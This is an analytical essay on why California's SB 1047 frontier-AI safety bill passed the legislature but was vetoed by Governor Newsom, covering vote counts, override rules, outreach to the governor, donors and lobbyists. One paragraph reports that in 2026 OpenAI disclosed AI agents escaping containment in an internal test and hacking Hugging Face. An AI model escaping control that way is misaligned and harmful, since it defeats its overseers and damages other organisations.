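# Lessons from the SB 1047 Veto: Winning Over the Governor as Well as the Legislature

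## How SB 1047 passed the legislature and why the governor could still stop it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. It would have created binding safety duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, when neither California nor the US Congress had imposed any. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February. Both chambers of the legislature passed it by wide margins in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

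A California bill normally needs three approvals: from the Senate, from the Assembly and from the governor. SB 1047 won two of them.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to few developers. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by further training ("fine-tuning") a covered model at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill applied to developers of these models wherever they were based, as long as they did business in California.

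The bill targeted "critical harm", which meant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, crimes of similar scale that an AI system committed autonomously, and other harms of comparable severity.

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully and had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The state Attorney General could see the unredacted protocol. The developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. From January 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would report safety incidents to the Attorney General. The bill also protected employees who disclosed violations or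 dangers, and it required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained that developers could face liability if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill also sought to promote AI development through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but the legislature would have to fund it in a later budget.

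In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside organisations that help write it and campaign for it are its sponsors. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. Three other Democratic senators were coauthors.

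### The August amendments

The bill changed ten times between its introduction and its final text. The most important changes came in mid-August 2024, when Wiener rewrote several provisions in response to advice from industry.

Until then the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and required developers to certify their compliance to it under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped the division and the perjury clause. Developers would instead send an ordinary statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The bill kept a smaller body, the Board of Frontier Models, which could approve regulations updating the definition of a covered model.

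The central prohibition also narrowed. The July text barred release where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm, which the August text changed to "will cause or materially enable". "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" as the legal standard for developers, and the Labor Commissioner lost the power to bring suits. These changes favoured the companies, but the August text also brought the first annual audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

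The bill that reached Newsom was already a compromise, but Wiener had negotiated it with critics in industry and the legislature. Those negotiations may not have addressed the governor's own objections.

### The votes

SB 1047 met almost no recorded opposition in its first five months. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that four committees approved it between April and June with no votes against. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, and LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the other seven of the 40 senators did not vote.

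Dissent in the Assembly grew over the summer. The judiciary committee approved the bill 9–1 in early July, and the appropriations committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, approved it 11–3 on 15 August. The full Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August.

The Senate then had to vote on the amended bill, because both chambers must approve the same text. It approved the Assembly's version 30–9 on 29 August. No votes had risen from one to nine since May, even though the bill had become milder in most respects. At most seven of the eight additional no votes could have come from senators who didn't vote in May, so at least one senator who supported the bill in May opposed it in August.

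These were still comfortable margins. An ordinary bill needs a majority of each chamber's full membership, or 21 senators and 41 Assembly members. SB 1047 received nine more votes than it needed in the Senate and seven more in the Assembly.

Support in the Assembly was weaker than the margin suggests. Three quarters of those who voted supported the bill, but the 48 ayes made up only 60 per cent of the chamber's 80 seats. Fifteen members recorded no vote, and one seat was vacant. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) suggests that most of the fifteen were present, since thirteen of them had voted on a housing bill just before SB 1047. The journal does not give their reasons, but legislators commonly abstain to withhold support from a colleague's bill without openly opposing it.

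### From the legislature to the governor's desk

After the last vote, legislative staff prepare the official final text, a step called enrolment, and deliver the bill to the governor. SB 1047 arrived at 3 p.m. on 9 September, eleven days after the Senate's final vote.

The signing window, the limited period in which a governor must act on a bill, opens in practice when the bill is delivered. In the second year of California's two-year legislative session, the constitution gives the governor until 30 September to decide on bills that the legislature passed before 1 September and that reached the governor's desk around or after that date. Newsom therefore had three weeks to decide on SB 1047 after formally receiving it, and he vetoed it one day before the deadline.

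A governor has three choices at this point, as CALBO's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a guide from an association of California building officials, sets out:

- **Signature.** The bill becomes law.
- **Veto.** The governor returns the bill with written objections to the chamber where it began, in this case the Senate.
- **No action.** If the deadline passes without a signature or a veto, the bill becomes law anyway.

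A California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by the deadline. In some other systems, an executive can block a bill at the end of a session by leaving it unsigned (a "pocket veto"). A California governor who wants to stop a bill has to do so openly and give reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

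The governor cannot amend a bill. He can strike or reduce individual items of spending, but SB 1047 appropriated no money, so Newsom had to accept or reject the whole text. Any change that might have made the bill acceptable to him had to be made before the end of August. After that, advocates could still try to persuade him, but they could no longer offer changes to the bill.

### Counting the votes for an override

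The legislature can override a veto by passing the bill again in each house with "two-thirds of the membership concurring," under Article IV of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*. The house where the bill began votes first, and the other house votes only if the first vote succeeds.

An override requires two thirds of each house's membership, which counts all seats, including those of members who are absent or choose not to vote. That is 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. Abstaining therefore has the same effect on an override as voting no.

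In August, the Senate's 30 ayes were three more than an override needed, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. The Assembly vote would have been enough if the rule counted only members who voted, since 48 of 64 is 75 per cent. On paper, the thirteen abstainers in the housing-bill comparison were decisive, and the seven Democrats among them could have supplied the six missing votes from within the governor's own party.

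That calculation rests on the generous assumption that everyone who voted for the bill in August would have voted for it again over Newsom's objections. A legislator risks little by supporting a colleague's bill when the governor has not yet taken a position, but voting to override a governor is much more hostile.

### Why overrides almost never happen

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, when Jerry Brown was first in office.

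A shortage of votes cannot explain a gap that long, because Newsom has vetoed bills that passed both chambers with far more than two thirds of the vote. SB 892, another AI bill from 2024, would have set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems. Its history on LegiPlex shows that no legislator voted against its final form on the floor. Newsom vetoed it nine days before SB 1047, citing cost and disruption to existing projects. In 2025 he vetoed SB 5, a bill on local tax financing and protected farmland, which drew only eight votes against it across the two chambers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026) still listed SB 5 the following January among 49 Senate bills awaiting a possible override vote.

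| Vetoed bill | Subject | Senate ayes (27 needed to override) | Assembly ayes (54 needed to override) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety of frontier AI models | 30 | 48 |
| SB 892 (2024) | State purchases of automated decision systems | 40 | 75 |
| SB 5 (2025) | Local tax financing and farmland | 33 | 67 |
| SB 7 (2025) | Automated decision systems at work | 28 | 45 |

The governor could still stop SB 1047 partly because the legislature does not have to vote on a veto. Legislators have 60 days to consider one if they choose to, not counting days in joint recess, as Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), the official file for 8 October, lists SB 1047 as item 62, with the formal question of whether it should become law "notwithstanding the objections of the Governor". If legislators do nothing within the 60 days, the California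 Globe notes, the bill drops off the file and the veto takes effect.

Legislators had even less time to override the veto of SB 1047. The two-year session had finished its ordinary business at the end of August and legally ended on 30 November. Leaders would have had to bring members back to Sacramento during or just after an election season to vote against their own governor. The Senate recorded no further action on the bill.

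Party politics is the other likely reason. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers, which Ballotpedia's *California State Legislature* calls a trifecta. To override the veto, Democratic leaders would have had to schedule a vote that would publicly defeat the head of their own party in the state. Members also have other bills that the governor could veto. On the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, it passed two other bills by Wiener, on data collection and pharmacy benefits, and both had to get past Newsom too. He would have decided on that year's bills before an override vote was possible, but an author who plans to introduce more the next year has good reason to preserve the relationship.

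Governors also tend to invite legislators to try again when they veto a bill. In the same Senate file, Newsom asked legislators to return with a revised civil rights bill and committed to legislation on lobbying by former officials that would bind both legislators and his own administration. In his SB 1047 veto message, he promised to work with the legislature on AI regulation. Wiener sharply criticised the veto, but in the same statement he looked forward to engaging with the governor's new group of AI experts, and in 2025 he introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. A legislator who can try again with a new bill gives up a good deal by seeking an override instead, which no California legislator had won since the 1970s.

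These are inferences from the incentives legislators face. Wiener's statement on the veto does not discuss an override or why nobody attempted one.

SB 1047 fell six Assembly votes short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Those votes might not have saved it, since SB 892 passed unanimously and Newsom's veto of that bill still stood. SB 1047's large majority was enough to send it to Newsom's desk, but its supporters still needed his consent.

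## What contact advocates had with the governor's office, and whether more would have helped

Before his proposal reached Newsom, Wiener spent about a year seeking views on it from investors, technology executives and academics, including people who later fought the bill. In his public accounts of that year, he doesn't mention any early discussion with the governor's office, and he says it did not engage with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature.

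### A year of consultation

Wiener published an outline of the bill, SB 294, in September 2023. It was an intent bill, a type that describes what lawmakers plan to do but cannot go through the normal process until its author adds full legal text. He said in his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that he would collect comments that autumn and bring forward a complete bill in January.

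SB 294 already contained much of what became SB 1047, including safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm, customer checks by cloud companies and the CalCompute cluster. Its duties would apply to models above a certain level of training compute. Newsom's main criticism of SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size, and his office had a year's notice of that feature.

In his September 2023 press release, Wiener mentioned an executive order on AI that Newsom had issued a few weeks earlier. Wiener said he wanted to develop the framework with researchers, industry leaders, security experts and labour leaders, but did not mention the governor's staff. This is weak evidence that he overlooked them, since a senator can contact the governor's office directly.

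Wiener described his private outreach two years later in a podcast interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025). He said he texted a link to SB 294 to venture capitalists and senior technology figures, whether or not he expected them to like it, and got very little feedback. He said he also sent drafts of SB 1047, before introducing it in February 2024, to several people who later opposed it. Some barely responded, while others thought the draft looked reasonable. Wiener declined to name them, so this part of his account is hard to check.

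Senator Scott Wiener said the bill attracted little discussion for its first three months, until several prominent Twitter accounts attacked it. He then amended the provisions on open-source models and shutdown. He also met his critics in person. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he listed meetings with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and large technology companies. In July he faced hostile questions from founders at an event hosted by the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

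Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office as the bill went through the Senate and Assembly. In his official response to the veto, he said he would have welcomed Newsom's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill".

Neither statement makes clear whether Wiener had asked the office for its views. It is also unclear whether the bill's sponsors sought a meeting before the final votes. Staff may have talked privately, and Wiener had good reason after the veto to stress the governor's silence. Eight members of Congress who opposed the bill did write to Newsom about it in August, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in 2026.

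Newsom negotiated over at least two other technology bills that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. When he vetoed a bill requiring human operators in driverless trucks, he said he had offered several amendments that were not accepted. He also took part in, and committed state money to, a deal that replaced a bill requiring Google and Meta to pay news publishers. His office could therefore intervene before a bill reached his desk. If Wiener is right that it did not do so on SB 1047, it may not have formed a view in time, or it may not have wanted a deal.

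### Newsom's signals before the veto

In August, the sponsors publicly focused on the legislature. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, discussed the bill on 19 August on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said he was "cautiously optimistic" that it would get through the Assembly. The host had promised in her introduction that he would give his view on how likely the bill was to become law, but he did not estimate the chance that Newsom would sign it. When the host asked about next steps, she mentioned only the Assembly and Senate. Calvin encouraged Californians who supported the bill to call their representatives. He also acknowledged that it might fail and have to return in another session.

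Newsom gave his clearest public warning on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that he feared the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything." In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024), he described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical". He signed several bills on deceptive election content on stage that day.

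The speech lowered expectations that SB 1047 would become law. The implied chance on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20% that day, according to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought the speech had made a veto obvious to anyone paying attention. Traders were less certain, and the blogger Scott Alexander put the odds at 33% on the day before the veto in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

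Newsom also presented himself as undecided. At the conference, he told the Los Angeles Times that he had just watched two AI leaders argue backstage over whether he should sign. He called SB 1047 the rare kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. A governor facing pressure from both sides has good reason to sound open-minded, so his remarks do not prove that either side could still have changed his mind.

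If Newsom did mean it, supporters still had a chance to persuade him in September, though they could no longer offer him a different bill.

Wiener later misremembered one of these signals, saying in the *Scaling Laws* interview that the veto message had described the bill as creating "its own weather system". The phrase is not in the message Newsom published, and the Los Angeles Times reports that he said it at Dreamforce, twelve days before the veto. This small mistake is a reason for some caution about Wiener's undocumented recollections of texts and drafts from 2023.

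### The campaign for a signature

Supporters contacted the governor's office in large numbers after the bill passed. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action said more than 4,000 people called the office in September to ask Newsom to sign. Over 7,000 signed a petition sponsored by Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns on technology policy.

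The broad coalition included the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the state labour federation and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than 125 people in entertainment signed a letter to Newsom. On the day of the Dreamforce speech, Wiener held an online press conference with women's, youth and medical advocates, according to the National Organization for Women's *In Dreamforce ‘stunt,’ Newsom signs AI bills to rein in election misinformation*.

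This campaign could show Newsom that the bill had support, but it could not resolve his objections to the text.

Polls also showed majority support for the bill, though less than Wiener later suggested. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that commissions polls, first found 59% of respondents in favour and 20% against. Ball then helped AIPI write a more neutral question, which presented the arguments for and against in random order. Mowshowitz reported the result as 62% for and 25% against. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill. The margin barely changed with the new wording, so the earlier result was probably not due to a slanted question.

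In 2025 Wiener recalled statewide support "pushing 80%" and said the evidence included polling conducted jointly by supporters and opponents. The joint poll with Ball found less support, 62% to 25%, or about 71% with undecided voters excluded. Wiener may have been thinking of the 77% support among California voters that the sponsors cited in their press release. The sponsors did not name that poll or give its wording, so the gap could have come from the question, the sample or the treatment of undecided voters. The joint poll is the better guide because a critic helped write it.

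Public support for the bill may have mattered little to Newsom. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, accepted that most voters had not thought much about it and did not see it as a priority. A governor can veto a popular bill with little political risk if few people will remember it when they vote.

### Could amendments have met Newsom's objections?

Newsom gave four main reasons for the veto. Earlier talks could have addressed some of them more easily than others.

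Newsom's central complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Legislators could have lowered the thresholds, or given the Board of Frontier Models more freedom to add smaller models that proved dangerous. Calvin had conceded to 80,000 Hours in August that the bill would miss some dangerous models, and called that objection "quite fair".

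But Calvin explained that Wiener had added the $100 million threshold partly to answer fears that the bill would burden startups. Covering smaller models would have revived those fears and Newsom's own worry about a chilling effect. Mowshowitz argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to draw a veto, and Alexander found no group that wanted SB 1047 rejected for being too lenient on small models. Both men supported the bill, but opponents' complaints about its effect on startups also suggest that broadening it would have made a veto more likely.

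Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for how people would use a model. It made no distinction for high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data, and in his view it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. SB 1047 put duties on the developer before anyone knew what a model would be used for, because its supporters feared that a capable model could be turned to almost any purpose once released. Early talks could have revealed this disagreement, but to resolve it Wiener would have had to give up the bill's basic approach and regulate uses instead.

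The two offices had more room to bargain over innovation. In his veto message, Newsom warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and at Dreamforce he had singled out open-source developers. Wiener had already weakened several provisions in response to similar complaints from industry. If the governor had made a specific request, Wiener could have considered a clearer exemption for open models, weaker liability or a bill limited to disclosure. He might have refused, and Newsom might have vetoed the bill anyway.

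Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and flexible enough to keep pace with them. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing, and to risk analyses by California agencies under his 2023 executive order. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The bill did have some flexibility. Calvin said it avoided prescribing detailed precautions and relied on general duties such as reasonable care. An earlier conversation might have led to requirements that were tied to the federal guidance or delayed until the state had finished its analyses. But if Newsom wanted the research before any legislation, advocates could have satisfied him only by waiting.

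In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Wiener told Mission Local that critics who had dismissed such risks as science fiction were wrong, while Newsom's office defended its record by pointing to the narrower law he signed in 2025. The incident makes the risks look far less hypothetical than they did in 2024, but supporters didn't have this evidence when Newsom was deciding on SB 1047.

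In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He did not reject the bill on the ground that regulation should be left to Congress. If the message reflected Newsom's real views, Wiener did not need to persuade him that California should act.

Many supporters did not believe that the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that Newsom could have contacted the bill author's office at any stage to say the bill did not go far enough. Newsom could also have accepted rules for large models and asked the legislature to expand them later. This is a strong reply to the complaint about thresholds, which had been public for months and which the governor's office could have raised in a phone call. It is a weaker reply to the objection about uses, which no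 quick amendment would have resolved.

### Engage early, redesign the bill, or accept the odds

In complaining about the timing of Newsom's input, Wiener came closer than any other leading supporter to saying that the two offices should have talked earlier. But he blamed the governor's office and did not say that he should have approached it sooner. The advice to engage a governor early is therefore an inference from what went wrong.

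There is a reasonable case for that advice. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that many people in Sacramento could not judge how the bill would affect the industry. He speculated that Newsom's office, faced with so many warnings from companies, might have decided that a veto was safer. If so, technical briefings in the spring could have given the governor's staff time to check those warnings before the lobbying peaked.

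Other commentators blamed the bill's design. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute argued that the bill wrongly targeted a general-purpose technology instead of specific high-risk applications. He compared its liability rules to penalising carmakers for accidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, also a free-market think tank, faulted the bill for "treating the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky". The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047* quotes him approvingly.

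Bailey's comparison omits an important limit: SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, but did not make them responsible for every misuse of their models. Calvin had answered a similar analogy in August by noting that an engine maker can be liable if it ignores a safer design. Still, Bailey and Thierer identified the feature that Newsom criticised, and their explanation fits his veto message better than any theory about missed meetings.

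Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and seeking agreement on each. Alexander doubted this would help, arguing that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 and large technology companies had ignored the concessions. That is a fair account of how those companies behaved, but Newsom could have signed a compromise that they still opposed.

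The most pessimistic view is that no amount of contact would have worked. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, and called him "actually quite risk-averse". Alexander, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, thought its opponents won because they had spent decades building political influence that the AI safety movement lacked.

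These explanations make the veto look more certain than it did in early September, when traders gave the bill close to an even chance. Those odds may have been wrong, as Ball believed. The driverless truck bill is better evidence that more contact would not have helped, because contact with a governor is of little use to advocates who cannot accept his terms. Newsom says he offered amendments to that bill and its backers did not accept them, and he vetoed it for the second year running.

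Wiener might not have accepted Newsom's terms for SB 1047. But if he had known them before the end of August, he could have chosen between a narrower bill and a likely veto.

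## How donors, lobbyists and members of Congress reached the governor

SB 1047's opponents were writing to Newsom while its supporters were still working on the legislature. On 15 August, two weeks before the Assembly passed the bill, eight California Democrats in Congress urged him to veto it. Other opponents had given money to keep him in office, or had reportedly hired a lobbyist who had advised him for more than a decade. There is good evidence that these people could reach the governor, but much less evidence about what they told him.

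### Donors

Most accounts of donor influence centre on Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor. In 2021 Newsom faced a recall election, a vote on whether to remove him before his term ended. The Los Angeles Times lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to the campaign against the recall. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Conway gave $200,000 and also helped to organise the industry's support for Newsom.

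The evidence that Conway lobbied Newsom over SB 1047 is weaker. In Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte named him among the wealthy investors who fought the bill. Alexander, again relying on anonymous sources, wrote that Conway "apparently lobbied" against it. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in the AI newsletter Transformer, repeated reports that Conway lobbied hard and added that he seemed to threaten Wiener's career. None of these writers describes a conversation between Conway and Newsom about the bill.

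Conway's financial interest is also complicated. According to Transformer, he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. OpenAI opposed the bill, but Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener accepted some of its amendments. Alexander said he did not fully understand Conway's opposition and thought it might be out of conviction.

The evidence that two other investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, influenced Newsom is even weaker. Both opposed the bill and praised the veto, and Alexander guessed that "something vaguely similar" to Conway's influence applied to them. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, also thanked Newsom publicly. Their praise doesn't show that they influenced the decision, since people who had no part in it could have liked it just as much.

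Some of the same donors had supported Wiener. White and Korte noted that Conway had backed both men, and The Intercept (2026) reported that Wiener owed much of his political strength to donors to his housing causes, including Tan. Wiener pressed on with SB 1047 anyway, so these investors' donations did not guarantee his cooperation on this bill.

Newsom's personal ties to the industry predate the recall. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008. Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his eldest child. Friends like these can give the governor their views without hiring a lobbyist.

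### Hired lobbyists

Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers, according to *Lies and deception*, an article by Garrison Lovely and a co-author. Transformer identified the adviser as Jason Kinney. Both articles were written by supporters of SB 1047, and neither gives the fee or describes any meeting between Kinney and Newsom about the bill.

Kinney's closeness to the governor is much better documented. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) described Kinney as a strategist, speechwriter and unofficial fixer for Newsom, whom he met in 2002. During the pandemic, Newsom attended Kinney's fiftieth birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant. The dinner added to public anger at Newsom before the recall election that Conway later helped him survive.

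Kinney's lobbying firm, Axiom Advisors, opened shortly after Newsom's election and reported $10.9 million in lobbying income between his inauguration in January 2019 and September 2020. Capitol Weekly ranked it third among the state's lobbying firms in the second quarter of 2024, with receipts of $2.33 million. That total covers all of Axiom's clients, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone spent on SB 1047.

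After the dinner, Newsom's office barred paid advisers to the governor, his campaigns or the state Democratic Party from lobbying the administration. The rule did not cover unpaid advice, which Kinney also gave. His firm, Axiom, said he kept a firewall between his work for Newsom and its clients. Newsom's spokeswoman said the governor had never hesitated to refuse old friends. The Los Angeles Times found that Axiom's clients had a mixed record. Netflix, for example, paid the firm $52,500 in one quarter to work on a tax credit that failed.

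Lobbying filings reveal little more. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Google then reported spending $10.7 million from July to September, almost 90 times what it spent in the same months of 2023. CalMatters (2024) traced most of that money to a different fight, so the increase is not strong evidence of a campaign against SB 1047.

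Google paid $9.75 million of that sum to two associations, which ran advertisements against bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $950,000 for everything else, including lobbying on more than 30 bills. Wiener said that Google's work against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online. On 13 September Google also gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor, but not to Newsom's.

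No one can tell from lobbying filings how much companies spent trying to persuade the governor, because California does not require lobbyists to disclose which offices or staff they meet, or which lobbyist worked on which bill (CalMatters, 2025). When CalMatters measures lobbying success, it counts opposition to a bill as successful only if the bill fails in the legislature, so by that measure the companies that opposed SB 1047 lost.

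Trade groups also wrote to Newsom openly. In August, opponents asked for a veto in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. A business coalition did the same on 6 September, three days before the bill reached his desk, in a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). The National Venture Capital Association sent its own request on 12 September (NVCA, 2024). The first two letters criticized the bill for regulating the development of AI instead of its use or misuse, an objection that became one of Newsom's main reasons for the veto. The business coalition also warned of "far reaching implications for state revenues".

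### Members of Congress and Fei-Fei Li

The congressional campaign is the best documented of the three because its members published their letters. On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely gave the legislature her views but had not expected SB 1047 to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), disputing several of her claims and arguing that safety and innovation were complementary.

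On 15 August, while the bill was still before the legislature, Lofgren wrote to Newsom with seven colleagues, including Anna Eshoo, whose district covered Palo Alto, and Ro Khanna. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the letter a rare move into state politics. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, on 19 August. Lofgren also contacted other legislators before a key vote, White and Korte reported. A few days after the letter to Newsom, a Roll Call photographer pictured her sitting with him at the Democratic National Convention. The photograph does not show whether they discussed the bill, but she could easily have raised it there.

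The eight members told Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They said the bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks" over "demonstrable AI risks" such as disinformation and deepfakes. A month later at Dreamforce, Newsom drew the same distinction. In his veto message, he also called for regulation based on empirical analysis.

This overlap is the closest thing to documented evidence that outsiders influenced Newsom's reasoning, but it doesn't prove they did, since many critics of the bill made the same distinction. Newsom also ignored one of Lofgren's main points. In the House Science Committee Democrats' statement on the veto, she said that AI risk should be handled at the federal level, whereas he had accepted that California might need to act alone.

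Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and a San Francisco Democrat close to Newsom, also called the bill "ill informed" in a statement. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress, and her daughter Christine may have wanted the seat too. White and Korte reported that many people saw Pelosi's statement as an attempt to undercut Wiener. If they were right, part of the opposition that reached Newsom had little to do with AI.

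Pelosi and the House members relied on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In an opinion article for Fortune on 6 August, Li (2024) had argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Wiener replied that the bill never required developers to be able to shut down modified copies outside their control, and amended the text to make this explicit.

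Li did not mention in the article that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI company. Lovely and his co-author argued that the firm's misleading claims gained credibility as they passed from Li to the House members and Pelosi. OpenAI then cited the politicians in its letter against the bill. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who campaigned against SB 1047, later told Fortune (2024) that, as a venture capitalist, he "clearly" had "a bias".

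The chain of citations made a few opponents sound like many independent ones, but it does not show that Li wrote what her investors wanted. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, reported that academics at several University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with their open models. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that Mozilla still wanted AI regulation.

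### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Alexander, Transformer and Lovely blamed the veto on industry influence. Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (Jacobin, 2024) called it "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, pointed to Newsom's presidential prospects and told White and Korte that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone planning to run.

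Kim-Mai Cutler, the investor who called Newsom risk-averse, also noted that the technology industry drives the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. The political scientist Thad Kousser thought uncertainty about a technical subject might have made a veto seem safer. Newsom may also have meant what he said about regulating AI lightly.

| Explanation | What Newsom would be expected to do |
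|---|---|
| Donor influence | Side with major donors on the bills they care about most |
| Presidential ambition | Avoid offending people who could fund or damage a national campaign |
| Tax revenue and caution | Reject bills that might drive companies or investment away, whoever their opponents are |
| Technical uncertainty | Put off binding rules and ask experts for advice |
| Belief in light regulation | Reject similar bills consistently, including when donors are not involved |

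Newsom did not always do what the technology industry asked. Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper told Roll Call that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, on subjects such as deepfakes, labelling and disclosure of training data. Newsom also signed a bill limiting addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups, one of which had Meta and Google as members.

His spokesman, Bob Salladay, cited this record in rejecting "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and said the state could both protect the public and encourage innovation. But a count of signed bills omits Newsom's vetoes. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, listed vetoes of bills on minors' data, browser privacy settings and crash reporting for driverless vehicles.

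Alexander explained the signed bills differently, saying that Newsom approved less important measures to hide donors' control over him. That is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because both vetoes and signatures would then count as evidence for it.

Elon Musk's support for the bill is also a poor test of whether donors influenced the veto. He was richer than any of the bill's opponents, but he had fallen out with Newsom after moving to the right and threatening to take his companies out of California. His case suggests only that wealth without a good relationship brings little influence. The support of Hollywood figures who urged Newsom to sign, including the director J.J. Abrams, is harder to reconcile with a donor theory, because entertainment is another traditional source of Democratic money.

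Presidential ambition could have pushed Newsom in either direction. A Democrat running for president needs technology donors, but he also needs unions, and the service workers' and actors' unions wanted him to sign. Stewart's explanation works only if Newsom feared the donors more than the unions.

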